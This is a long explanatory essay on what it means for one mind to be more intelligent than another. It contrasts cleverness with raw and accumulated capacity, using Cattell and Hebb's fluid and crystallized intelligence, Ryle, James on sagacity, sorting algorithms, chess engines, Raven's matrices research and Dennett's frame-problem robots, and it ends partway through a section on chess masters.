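# What "more intelligent" means: cleverness, capacity and the comparison of minds

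## What is being compared when one mind is called more intelligent

Intelligence is the general name for the abilities with which people, animals and machines solve problems and reach their goals. Most people treat it as a matter of degree, and psychologists have long tried to measure it. In 1905, Alfred Binet and Theodore Simon published an early scale made up of 30 short tests, which were given to Paris schoolchildren, as Brown (2016) recounts in *Hebb and Cattell*, a history of one theory of intelligence. It is less settled what such a ranking compares. One mind may do better than another because it uses its resources more cleverly or because it has more of them. What we should expect of a superintelligence, a hypothetical intellect far beyond the human one, also depends on what would put it ahead.

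Two doctors work at the same clinic. The younger one reasons brilliantly but has seen few patients, while the older one reasons slowly but has seen thousands. A thin man comes in, trembling and sweating, with bulging eyes and a swollen neck. The older doctor immediately thinks of an overactive thyroid because he has seen that combination many times. The younger doctor reaches the same answer by listing what could cause each sign and ruling out the alternatives. The next patient has symptoms that neither doctor has seen together. The older doctor has no past case to match her against, and the younger doctor diagnoses her first because he can work out which test would distinguish between the likely explanations.

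Two people could agree on every fact about both doctors and still disagree about which is more intelligent, because they mean different things by "more intelligent". Someone who means "gets most patients right in an ordinary week" will probably choose the older doctor, while someone who means "copes best with a new problem" will choose the younger.

### Cleverness and two kinds of capacity

*Cleverness* is getting a better result from the same resources and information, through a better method or by noticing what matters. Noticing means picking out, from everything present, the features that bear on the purpose at hand. To compare the doctors for cleverness, one would give them the same case notes, the same textbook and the same hour, and see who did better. (This is only roughly possible. Nobody can take thirty years of patients out of the older doctor's head before the test begins.)

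*Raw capacity* means a mind's processing resources, which are its speed, its memory and the number of things it can handle at once. Suppose the younger doctor can consider six possible diagnoses at once, while her colleague loses track after three. She may be using exactly the same method as he is, but with more capacity.

*Accumulated capacity* is the knowledge, practised skills, concepts and tools a mind can draw on, along with whatever it has taken from other people. It includes the older doctor's memories of his patients and the reference book on his shelf, if he knows how to use it.

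English speakers use "capacity" for both the room and the stock, much as "a big warehouse" might mean a large floor or a lot of goods. A fast computer with no data has a great deal of raw capacity but has accumulated nothing, while a slow expert has accumulated a lot with little raw capacity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, put the processing power of the human brain between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second and estimated when computers would match it. But he did not think that speed alone would make a machine as intelligent as a person. To get there by imitating the brain, he wrote, engineers would also need suitable learning rules, an adequate initial architecture and a rich flow of sensory input. The learning rules and the architecture are closer to method, and a stock of knowledge grows from the sensory input.

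"Memory" has the same double meaning. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues, 2023), a review of the psychology of medical skill, distinguishes working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about now and has sharp limits, from long-term memory, which has no clear practical limit. It cites an estimate that an average person knows about a billion bits, in a cortex with some 150 trillion synapses. So the younger doctor probably has room in memory for more cases but hasn't seen them yet.

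### Performance and what produces it

*Performance* is how well a system does on given tasks, whatever produced the result. Because it is the easiest of these things to observe, people can be tempted to judge which system is more intelligent by performance alone.

Vastola (2025), in the essay *What is intelligence?*, tests that idea with an imaginary book that contains the best response to every situation a reader could be in. The reader looks up the right page and follows it. Judged by what it enables people to achieve, the book is superb, and Vastola is willing to call it intelligent even though it only stores answers. He concludes that intelligence depends equally on how well a system performs and on the constraints it performs under, such as limits on time, energy and storage. The book could not fit in the observable universe. Real minds have to compress what they know into rules and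 spend time applying them.

His own small example is adding two-digit numbers. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so a system that memorised every sum would need a table of 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries. A child who has learned to add column by column needs the 100 sums of single digits and the rule for carrying. Neither will make a mistake on two-digit sums, though the child will take longer because the table gives each answer in a single step. The table is useless for three-digit sums, which the child can do by the same method as before. A tester who had only the two-digit scores would have called the two systems equal (or ranked the table higher, if speed counted) and could not have predicted how they would differ on three-digit sums.

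The same problem affects tests on people. The psychologist Raymond Cattell wanted a measure of general intelligence that culture and schooling would not distort, and with colleagues he wrote down what he took to go into a test score. Brown reproduces the equation:

*P* = *G* + *dG* + *c* + *t* + *f* + *fv* + *e* + *K*

Here *P* is performance on the test. *G* is the innate endowment for general ability, which Cattell and his colleagues guessed might depend on the number of neurons in the brain, and *dG* is what the environment has added to that ability. The term *c* is how close the person's cultural background is to the test material, and *t* is familiarity with tests. The term *f* covers fatigue and similar fluctuations, *fv* covers changes in will and interest, *e* covers chance error, and *K* covers special abilities. An immigrant child with a high *G* and a low *c* can get the same *P*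 as a native-born child with a low *G* and a high *c*, and the score alone can't distinguish them. Simply adding the terms is surely inadequate, because the younger doctor applies her reasoning to her knowledge, so an extra fact may help her more than it would help someone who reasons badly. That makes it even harder to infer the cause of a score.

Evidence about real doctors has this difficulty throughout, but it gives some support to the picture of the older doctor. Caddick and colleagues report that changes in step-by-step deductive reasoning do not seem to explain how novices become experts. Experts can still reason that way when they need to, but they also have many past patients to compare with the present one. In one study, dermatologists reading slides were faster on those they got right than on those they got wrong. Remembered patients can also mislead. After a patient on the blood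 thinner warfarin had a severe bleed, physicians were about 20% less likely to prescribe the drug to other patients with the same heart condition for at least a year, although it was standard treatment.

Caddick and colleagues describe a systematic review of 62 studies, of which 45 found that older or longer-serving physicians did worse on some or all outcomes. Thirteen found no association, and the remaining four found either an improvement or a rise followed by a fall. This favours the younger of the two doctors, but it is weak evidence about why she does better. Older physicians may think more slowly, but they also trained longer ago, under standards that have since changed, and many have narrowed their practice. In one study of an American certification exam, age predicted worse answers on questions where the standard of care had changed over the previous 30 years, but not on those where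 it had stayed the same. That looks more like outdated knowledge than declining mental processing. The study is old, though, and today's physicians have a different system of continuing education.

Some results point the other way. *The Impact of Emergency Physician Seniority on Clinical Efficiency*, a study of three hospitals, compared emergency physicians with more than ten years of experience against their junior colleagues. The senior physicians took longer to write prescriptions and to decide where patients should go next, and they ordered fewer diagnostic procedures. Their seniority was also associated with a lower death rate in the department. They resemble the older doctor in the example, who is slow and effective. But all three hospitals belonged to one health-care system and the researchers could adjust for only a few other factors, so the study shows only an association.

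### Cattell's fluid and crystallized intelligence

In a later paper, published in 1943 and concerned with measuring adult intelligence, Cattell attributed test scores to two kinds of mental capacity, a distinction psychologists still use. *Fluid* ability is a general ability to perceive relations between things, whether new or old; psychologists now describe it as the ability to solve novel problems by reasoning. *Crystallized* ability consists of habits of making distinctions in a particular field. These habits were originally built by fluid ability but no longer need it to work. In a draft of the theory, Cattell compared crystallized ability to a "dead coral formation", whose outline shows how far the living coral once grew.

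He made the split because a single score meant different things at different ages. He argued that every intelligence test measures both abilities at once. In children fluid ability dominates, and since it is general, a child who does well on one test tends to do well on the others. After adolescence fluid ability slowly declines while established habits persist, so an adult's best scores come mostly from crystallized ability. An adult and a child with equal scores might therefore have little in common intellectually.

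Cattell found a further reason in the effects of brain injury, where he owed a good deal to Donald Hebb, a psychologist who had tested patients after brain surgery. One of them, a man of 30, had lost his right temporal lobe to an operation for epilepsy eight years before. He scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests but below the mean on non-verbal ones such as mazes and block patterns, and he failed one test completely. Hebb noted that without the other tests, the man's high score on the Stanford-Binet scale, together with his manner and conversation, might easily have been taken as proof that his intelligence was intact. Hebb also found that injury early in life lowered verbal and non-verbal abilities alike, whereas injury in adulthood could largely spare established abilities, particularly vocabulary. He explained the difference by supposing that people need much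 more intellectual power to develop a way of solving a problem than to keep using it. He called the power intelligence A and its lasting products intelligence B. Brown concludes from the two men's letters of 1941 that Cattell took over Hebb's two types and renamed them. Cattell credited Hebb in his paper with having independently stated two thirds of the theory, and in later life he maintained that they had arrived at it separately.

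Fluid intelligence does not exactly match cleverness, nor does crystallized intelligence exactly match accumulated capacity. Fluid intelligence mixes cleverness with raw capacity. A person can get the same score on an unfamiliar puzzle by spotting the relation that matters or by trying out relations quickly and keeping track of more of them. In research on ageing, Caddick and colleagues report that performance on fluid tasks falls steadily from about the age of 20, as do basic processing speed and working memory, and that the losses in speed and memory may account for at least part of the fall in fluid performance. If so, an older person with a lower fluid score may have kept all of his methods but lost some speed in using them. Cattell listed how much weight to give speed against accuracy among the unsolved problems of adult testing.

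Crystallized intelligence is closer to accumulated capacity, but it is narrower because it covers only what a person has learned and leaves out resources such as reference books and laboratories. It also includes something that looks a lot like cleverness. Hebb described part of adult intelligence as a "store of solutions", in which he included points of view, methods of approach and ways of seeing things. When the older doctor first realised, decades ago, that he should look at a trembling patient's neck, he was noticing what mattered. He now does it from habit. This can fairly be called both cleverness and accumulated capacity, since a learned method is something he owns and it also helps him get more out of the same facts. The difference between him and the other doctor is one of cleverness if she has had the same chance to learn the method and hasn't picked it up, and one of accumulated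 capacity if nobody ever showed her such a patient.

### Bostrom's definition of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. Because the definition is about performance, it doesn't matter how the intellect gets its results. A machine could qualify by reasoning like the younger doctor, only far better, or by working like the older doctor and matching each problem against a stock of cases larger than any human could collect.

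Bostrom's earlier definition, in the 1998 paper, was of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He noted that this left open how such an intellect would be built, which could be as a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. It also left open what makes the intellect superior, since two digital computers could both qualify, one through better methods and the other through sheer speed. Companies and the scientific community fail the 1998 definition, he wrote, partly because they do worse than a single brain in many fields (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community") and partly because they are not intellects at all. Only the second reason goes beyond performance. In the book he distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence, according to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading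 guide to the chapter, but these are all forms of what he has already defined, and the definition does not specify which.

Vastola reports a talk in which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, argued that people don't need a precise definition of intelligence to see AI models improving. The Wright brothers made longer and longer flights between 1903 and 1905 without first defining flight. This seems right about performance, since a spectator could have confirmed the Wrights' progress with a stopwatch. But an aeroplane can stay up longer because it has a better wing or a bigger fuel tank, and anyone who wanted to predict how far next year's machine would fly had good reason to ask which of these had changed.

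## Cleverness as a better method with the same resources

A is cleverer than B at a task if A gets a better result with the same information, time and memory, just as an aeroplane with a better wing flies further on the same fuel.

This definition ranks minds only for a particular task and a particular amount of resources. Suppose Anna beats Ben at chess when each has five minutes for the whole game, and Ben beats Anna when each has two hours. Anna is then cleverer at the shorter time limit and Ben at the longer one, but the definition doesn't settle who is cleverer at chess overall. Anyone comparing them also has to decide what counts as information. If Ben has studied a book of openings and Anna hasn't, a fair test would either let Anna study it too or start from positions the book doesn't cover.

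### Ryle on doing things intelligently

This view has its philosophical root in the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, which holds that a person who acts intelligently first considers a rule in his head and then carries it out. On this account, a chef recites the recipe to himself before he cooks.

Ryle's main objection is a regress. People can consider a rule well or badly. A chef knows thousands of rules and has to pick the one that suits the dish. If picking it intelligently required considering a second rule for choosing among them, he would have to pick that rule intelligently too, and he would never start cooking. So some actions must be intelligent without a prior act of thinking to make them so. Ryle concluded that someone who acts intelligently is doing "one thing and not two". A clown who trips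 on purpose makes much the same movements as a clumsy man, and the audience admires the tripping itself, which is well timed and well rehearsed.

"Intelligently" is an adverb of manner. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, compared it to "gracefully", since a graceful dancer needn't make any extra movements. Cleverness likewise lies in how a person uses the same resources.

However, Ryle thought intelligence required more than good results. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a trained seal performs its tricks perfectly, but we call only the clockmaker and the trainer intelligent. An intelligent person is ready to notice and correct his own mistakes and to learn from other people's examples. The definition above leaves this out. Taken literally, it would make one clock cleverer than another built from equally good parts if it kept better time. The best fix is probably to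 widen the task to include recovering when a first attempt goes wrong. A clock would do badly at this because it can't notice that it has begun to run slow.

### Kleinig's inference about measurement

The philosopher John Kleinig took Ryle's point about adverbs further. He thought that if people can do almost anything intelligently, and someone who does one thing intelligently may do another stupidly, there is no sensible way to measure a person's overall intelligence. He quoted a passage in which Ryle asks, "How much Efficiency is there in British Railways?" One can compare this year's punctuality or accident rate with last year's, or with those of the Belgian railways, but the comparisons don't add up to a total amount of efficiency. If a person's intelligence has no total amount either, it would make no sense to ask how much of it came from heredity and how much from upbringing, the way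 one can ask how much of a reservoir's water came from each stream.

A lecturer at the University of the West Indies, in course notes on Kleinig's argument, replies by comparing "intelligently" with another adverb, "quickly". A quick marathon takes far longer than a slow 1,000 metres, yet "quick" means roughly "in much less time than is normal for this" at either distance. It would be foolish to add up a runner's times over different distances, but one could standardise them by measuring how far each was from the usual time for that distance, then combine the results. Similarly, a prudent person tends to do things prudently, even if she is occasionally rash, and an intelligent person may be someone who tends to do many different things intelligently.

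In principle, this seems enough to refute the claim that measurement is impossible, but it doesn't determine how much weight each measure should get. Whether a punctual railway with many accidents ranks above a slow, safe one depends on how much accidents count, and an overall score for intelligence requires the same kind of choice. The choice matters less for people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so different reasonable mixtures of tests give similar rankings. A program that can only play chess has no such pattern, so its overall score would depend almost entirely on how much chess counted.

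### How much capacity a better method is worth

Sorting is a good place to work out the exchange rate between method and capacity, because one can count the steps. A teacher wants to put a stack of exam papers in alphabetical order. She could look through the whole stack for the first name, set that paper aside, look through the rest for the next name, and carry on. With *n* papers she makes up to *n* looks for each of *n* papers, or roughly *n*² steps. (The true figure is nearer half of that, because the stack shrinks.)

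She could instead arrange the papers into ordered pairs, merge the pairs into ordered fours, merge the fours into eights, and so on. To merge two ordered piles, she only has to compare their top papers at each step. Each round handles all *n* papers once. The number of rounds is the number of times she must double 1 to reach *n*, which is log₂*n*, so the total is about *n*·log₂*n* steps.

| Items to sort | Steps at *n*² | Steps at *n*·log₂*n* | Saving |
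|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 33 | 3 times |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | about 20,000,000 | 50,000 times |

The better method is faster by a factor of *n*/log₂*n*, which grows with the number of items, *n*. A computer 1,000 times faster running the worse method would finish first for up to about 13,700 items and take longer beyond that. With ten papers, hardly anyone would notice which method the teacher used, but with a million, the better method saves more time than almost any faster computer she could buy. The extra capacity needed to match a cleverer method therefore depends on the size of the task.

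Extra capacity also helps the better method more. If the teacher doubles her speed, she can sort only about 1.4 times as many papers in the same time with the *n*² method, but about 1.9 times as many by merging when the stack is around a million. "The same resources" must include memory as well as time. Merging needs extra table space for the new piles, so a teacher with a small desk would need a different fast method.

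### Chess programs

People can rarely count the steps in real problems so neatly, but chess programs come fairly close to allowing it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second. Kasparov could examine only a tiny fraction of that and relied on seeing which moves deserved attention.

In a 1,000-game chess match that the company DeepMind reported in 2018, its program AlphaZero beat the open-source program Stockfish, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth of the roughly 60 million that Stockfish examined.

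AlphaZero's win was probably not due to method alone, because positions per second is a poor measure of resources. AlphaZero ran a large neural network on every position it examined, using four specialised processors, while Stockfish made a quick calculation on ordinary processors. Measured by the amount of arithmetic, AlphaZero probably used more capacity than Stockfish. It did far more computation on each position and was better at choosing which positions to examine.

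A fairer comparison would change the program and keep the hardware. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated that Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips to reach that level in 1997. By this estimate, the better method made up for roughly the difference in computing power between the two machines. The estimate may somewhat overstate the contribution of method, since Stockfish's developers tune it by playing enormous numbers of test games on modern machines. Programmers in 1994 would have struggled to develop the program, even though their computers could have run it.

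Today's strongest engines combine the two approaches. Since 2020 Stockfish has judged positions with a small neural network, which runs fast enough that the program can still search many millions of positions each second. Leela Chess Zero, a leading rival, follows AlphaZero's design. Rating lists put the best engines above 3,600, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but nobody now expects a human champion to win a match against a top engine.

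### What separates high and low scorers on Raven's matrices

Nobody can copy one person's method into another person's head and keep everything else the same. Psychologists have come closest with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test often used to measure fluid intelligence. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last box empty. To pick the missing piece from eight options, the test-taker has to work out the rules by which the shapes change along the rows.

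Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, tracked the eye movements of 12 students who talked aloud while solving 34 of these problems, and asked another 22 students to explain the rules behind their answers. They then wrote two programs. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of the 34 problems, as many as the median student, and BETTERAVEN solved 32, about as many as the best.

The programs differed in two ways. BETTERAVEN could recognise a more abstract kind of rule, in which a shape appears in two boxes of a row and is absent from the third, whereas FAIRAVEN kept looking for a counterpart in every box. BETTERAVEN also managed its goals better. It worked on one rule at a time, recorded its progress and backtracked when a guess failed. FAIRAVEN tried to confirm all of its rules at once, and couldn't keep track of them on problems with three or four rules.

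Carpenter and colleagues then damaged BETTERAVEN in two ways. When they deleted the one abstract rule, which took away a method, the program failed nine more problems and fell to FAIRAVEN's level. When they instead restored the rule but let the program hold only three rules before it began to lose track of its goals, which mostly reduced its raw capacity, it solved 11 fewer. Even goal management isn't purely a matter of capacity, because working on one rule at a time takes less memory.

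The students' own descriptions also show differences in method. If a row has arrows pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock, one student might say that each row contains one of each arrow, and another that the arrow turns a third of a circle each time. On problems where students gave both kinds of description, those who described a change were wrong 31% of the time, and those who listed the values 53%. The highest scorers described changes 3.6 times as often as they listed values, while the lowest scorers did each about equally often. With 12 students this is only suggestive, and students who already understood a problem may have found it easier to describe the change.

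In a further experiment, Carpenter and colleagues held the method roughly constant by teaching 45 students the same strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The strategy requires the player to keep track of many subgoals. Students who made more errors on Raven's test also tended to make more on the puzzle, with a correlation of 0.77. Students taught the same method therefore still performed differently, and the differences are consistent with a limit on how many goals each person can hold in mind.

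*Strategy Use Fully Mediates the Relationship Between Working Memory Capacity and Performance on Raven's Matrices* (Gonthier and Thomassin, 2015) points more towards method. Some people solve a matrix by working out the missing piece and then looking for it among the options, while others eliminate the options that look wrong. In an experiment with 250 participants, leading people to use the first strategy weakened the link between their working memory and their scores. In a second study, with 93 participants, people's reports of their own strategy statistically accounted for the whole link.

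This suggests that people with more working memory do better on the test largely because they use a better strategy. But they may use that strategy because they have the memory for it, since working out the whole answer in advance means keeping several parts of it in mind. *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoners?* likewise reports that people who judge an argument by searching for a counterexample score higher on tests of IQ and reflective thinking than people who judge it by how likely the conclusion seems. The pilot study *Is the Correlation between Storage Capacity and Matrix Reasoning Driven by the Storage of Partial Solutions?* tested the capacity explanation by giving some people a sketchpad on which they could store partial answers while solving matrices. The researchers predicted that memory capacity would matter more for people without a sketchpad, but it didn't.

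### Spending more time and energy on hard problems

People who score higher on a reasoning test can take longer to reach correct answers, though one might expect them to finish sooner if they simply had better methods. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, looked at 1,176 people who had taken a 24-item matrix test with no time limit. The number of correct answers had a correlation of 0.72 with the typical time taken to reach one, even though people with higher scores did better on simple tests of processing speed.

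This could have been an artefact, because the items get harder and the test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so better solvers reach more of the slow items. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people item by item. Higher scorers were faster on the first eight items and slower on the other sixteen. Low scorers may also have been faster on hard items because some of their correct answers were lucky guesses, which would tend to be quick.

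This result makes it hard to use such scores as a measure of cleverness in the strict sense, because the higher scorers got better results with more time. To find out whether they also had better methods, a tester would have to give everybody the same number of minutes on each item, which would disadvantage anyone whose skill lies partly in knowing when to slow down. Cattell's problem of how much speed should count is still in dispute, according to *Process differences as a function of test modifications* (Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman, 2022).

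Schirner and colleagues also built simulated brains for 650 of the participants. In the simulations, more synchronised activity between brain regions slowed decisions and made them more accurate. This is one way a brain could trade speed for accuracy, but the researchers note that other mechanisms could explain the same data. In the real participants, the link between brain connectivity and solving time was weak, at 0.13.

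Studies of the brain's energy use give a similar picture. In 1988 Richard Haier and colleagues scanned eight people who were solving Raven's matrices and found that those with higher scores used *less* glucose in the cortex. This became known as the neural efficiency hypothesis, and it describes cleverness as a better method almost literally. But the sample was tiny, and Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink concluded in a 2009 review that the pattern holds mainly for easy and moderately difficult tasks. On very hard ones, they found, more able people often show more brain activity. *Strategic complexity and cognitive skills affect brain response in interactive decision-making* fits with these exceptions. In that study people played coordination games in a scanner, and a network involved in demanding tasks was engaged particularly in groups with higher Raven's scores. Able people seem to use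 less effort on easy problems and more on hard ones, which is a sensible method but doesn't mean they need fewer resources for every task.

### The objection that a method can be taught

The main objection to treating cleverness as separate from capacity is that people can teach methods. Once the teacher has learned to merge piles, she sorts as well as the person who invented merging. She seems only to have gained another skill, in which case cleverness is one more kind of accumulated capacity.

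There is some evidence for this. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study in which sixth-graders improved on the easier set of Raven's problems after being taught a general strategy like the one the two programs used. Fox (2013) found that people born around 1990 could match up the parts of matrix problems at a more abstract level than people born around 1940. He offered this as an explanation of the Flynn effect, the rise in test scores from one generation to the next. The brain can't have evolved much in fifty years, so the later group presumably learned to look at such problems this way from the world they grew up in.

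Ryle had an answer to part of the objection. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent could memorise them all and still play stupidly, because he might not see which maxim applies to the position on the board or how to apply it. Giving him more maxims about when to use the first ones wouldn't solve the problem, because he would have to know how to apply those too.

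This works for chess but not for sorting. The instructions for merging leave nothing to judgment, so even a machine can follow them. The University of the West Indies lecturer points out that much of school mathematics consists of routines like this, which are valuable because they let people get reliable answers without much natural talent. When a task has a complete method that anyone can learn, the objection is right, and being good at the task means having the method.

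A stronger reply is that finding a method differs from having it. *Rethinking Ryle*, an introduction to a later edition of Ryle's book, gives an example from cooking. A gifted chef invents dishes through training and flair, somebody else writes down what he does, and his wife follows the recipes. Even if her dinners taste as good as his, the recipes came from his cooking, and she had to learn to follow a recipe, which he never needed to do. The difference would show if neither of them had a recipe. In the same way, two people who have never heard of merging have the same information about how to sort, so if one of them works it out, it can't be because that person knew more sorting methods.

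BETTERAVEN matched the best student, but Carpenter and colleagues had given it all of its rules in advance, and it only had to recognise which ones applied. Most students also knew the common rules, but the abstract rule was unfamiliar, and a student who came up with it during the test did something that BETTERAVEN couldn't do. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported training a neural network on Stockfish's evaluations of positions from ten million games. The network played blitz chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead, but Stockfish had used search to produce the evaluations it learned from.

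The reply shows that not every method can come from a teacher, since somebody had to be first, but it doesn't show that the first person was clever. People also find methods by luck, by adapting something they learned in another field, or by trying a vast number of possibilities. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and developed its own way of judging positions by playing about 44 million games against itself. A person who learned to play well after a few thousand games would have needed far less experience to find a method, even if AlphaZero then beat her every time.

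## Cleverness as noticing what matters

Someone who learns chess well from far fewer games than AlphaZero needed must learn more from each game. She might pick out the few features of a position that decided the result and ignore the rest. The psychologist William James gave the classic account of this ability in the chapter on reasoning in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

### James on sagacity and learning

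On James's account, a reasoner starts from a concrete fact, S. She picks out one of its attributes, M, which she knows brings a consequence, P, and concludes that S will have P. For example, a shopper looks at a piece of cloth (S), sees that its colour comes from a chemically unstable dye (M), and expects the cloth to fade (P). Another shopper may correctly feel that the cloth will fade, but if he can't say what about the cloth would make it fade, James wouldn't call this reasoning.

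James called the ability to find M in S *sagacity*, and the ability to recall that M brings P *learning*. In one of his examples, a stove is filling a railway carriage with smoke while the train waits to leave. A passenger asks the brakeman to stop it, and the brakeman says it will stop once the train moves, because it always does. A sharper passenger could have worked this out with no past experience of the stove. He would have had to think of the smoke leaving the mouth of the pipe and remember that a fluid leaves a pipe faster when another fluid streams across the opening. Many passengers might know that law but never think about the mouth of the pipe.

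James thought sagacity was usually the rarer of the two. People can learn a rule once and keep it, but they have to find M afresh in each new thing, and everything has endlessly many properties. Once they have found M, P comes fairly easily because M has few consequences. "A door that won't open" suggests any number of ideas, while "a door scraping on its sill" suggests lifting the door. James allowed for exceptions in which the discovery is that M brings P, as when someone first found that the dye fades.

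James had no measurements to support this, but the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak came close to testing it in the early 1980s. They asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when a ray strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of students found it unaided. Of those who had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once, about 30% did. When the experimenters added that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%. So nearly half of the students who read the story could use it but didn't notice on their own that it applied to the tumour. This is only one kind of problem, but the result fits James's view well.

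James also held that no property of a thing is essential in itself. While he was writing, his paper mattered to him as a surface for ink, but it would have mattered as fuel if he had needed to light a fire. He defined a thing's essence as the property that matters so much to a person's present purpose that she can neglect the others. An army's supply officer, for example, considers how much a man eats, while a general considers how far the man can march.

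We can't rank two minds by what they notice until we have fixed an aim. Suppose a burglar and a house-buyer walk through the same house. The burglar notices the coin collection and the unlocked side door, and the buyer notices the damp ceiling. If the aim is to price the house, the buyer has done better. In 1978, Richard Anderson and James Pichert had people read a description of a house while imagining themselves in one of these roles. After writing down what they remembered, the readers were asked to switch roles, and they recalled details they had left out the first time. They had taken in more than they first reported, and their aim affected which details came to mind.

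Averaging the burglar's and the buyer's results over many aims would only bring back the problem of weights that Kleinig's railways raised.

### What a sign is worth

Once the aim is fixed, we can calculate how much noticing something is worth. Suppose a machine has one of two equally likely faults, and a repairer has time for only one repair. The right repair is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing, so if she guesses, she can expect 50. If she notices a rattle that points to the correct fault 90% of the time and acts on it, she can expect 90. Noticing the rattle was therefore worth 40.

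Her colleague misses the rattle but notices ten other things, such as the colour of the casing and the day of the week, none of them related to the fault. Ten yes-or-no signs have 1,024 possible combinations, all of which leave the two faults equally likely. He has noticed ten times as much and can still expect only 50. He may do worse in practice, because looking takes time.

The general formula for the value of a piece of information is

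value = Σₛ *P*(*s*) · maxₐ E[*U* | *a*, *s*] − maxₐ E[*U* | *a*]

Here *s* is a reading of the sign, *P*(*s*) is its probability, *a* is an action, and E[*U*] is the expected worth of the result. The formula averages the expected worth of the best action for each reading, weighted by the reading's probability, and subtracts the expected worth of the best action without the sign. For the rattle, this gives 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 − 50 = 40.

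A sign is therefore worth something only if it could change what the person does. If both faults needed the same repair, the rattle would be worth nothing, however reliable it was. A sign can also be worth nothing when she already has good information. Suppose the repairer finds a second, independent sign that is also right 90% of the time. If the two agree, she makes the repair she would have made anyway, and if they disagree, she is back to even odds and may as well follow the rattle. She can still expect 90. A third such sign does help, because she can go with the majority, which is right 97.2% of the time. Adding up the separate value of each thing somebody noticed is therefore not enough to judge how well she notices.

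### Why relevance is hard to find

The repairer's example assumes she already knows what a rattle means. Suppose instead she has a new kind of machine with 30 yes-or-no features, any of which might matter. These can combine in 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, ways. Checking one combination a second would take her 34 years.

If one feature is enough to tell which fault it is, she has only 30 to check. If it takes two together, there are 435 pairs, and if it takes five, there are 142,506 sets. A computer can easily check them all, but some rules will fit her records by luck. Say she has records of ten past repairs and tries one rule for each set of five, such as "it's the first fault if an odd number of these are present". A rule unrelated to the fault has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting all ten repairs, so she should expect about 139 worthless rules to fit perfectly. A faster search wouldn't rule them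 out. She needs more repairs to learn from, or some prior idea of which features are likely to matter.

People get many such ideas from what they already believe. James quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that chemists don't record the positions of the planets during an experiment, because experience has shown that the planets make no difference. Mill added that when people believed the planets did make a difference, leaving them out might have been bad science.

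The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), showed how hard it is to notice what matters with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has a spare battery in a room with a time bomb. R1 finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory but hasn't worked out that the bomb will come along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It is still deducing them when the bomb goes off, having just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

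More knowledge wouldn't have saved R1D1. Dennett imagines giving it the correct probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.999996 chance that there will be no live elephants in the room and a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to find the fact about the bomb among all the others before the bomb exploded. R2D1 fails because it spends its time examining each thing in order to ignore it. Dennett argues that a robot needs to leave most of its knowledge alone without first looking through it.

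AI researchers call this the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* separates a narrow version, about how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged, from a wider one about relevance. Researchers have more or less solved the narrow problem, but philosophers still dispute the wider one. One obstacle is that relevance depends on the task, as James thought. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard needs to notice that the cup is within reach if it is making tea, but that the shelf is bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. A designer could write rules for which facts matter in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context from its relevant features. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, much like the one Ryle found in the intellectualist legend.

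Dennett was writing about robots that stored their knowledge as something like a list of sentences. AI models trained on large amounts of text don't work through such a list, and they can usually spot the trouble with the bomb on the wagon, so the regress doesn't prevent machines from finding relevant facts in ordinary situations. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of *explaining*, without magic, how a system can be sensitive to relevance in this way. That difficulty remains, because engineers trained the models to do this without first having a theory of how it works.

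### What chess masters see

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how strong and weak chess players choose their moves. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that he found no large differences in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. But masters mostly considered good moves, while weaker players spent a long time working out the consequences of bad ones. Later studies have found that strong players also search more deeply. De Groot also showed players a position for five seconds or less and asked them to rebuild it. Masters could typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back correctly.

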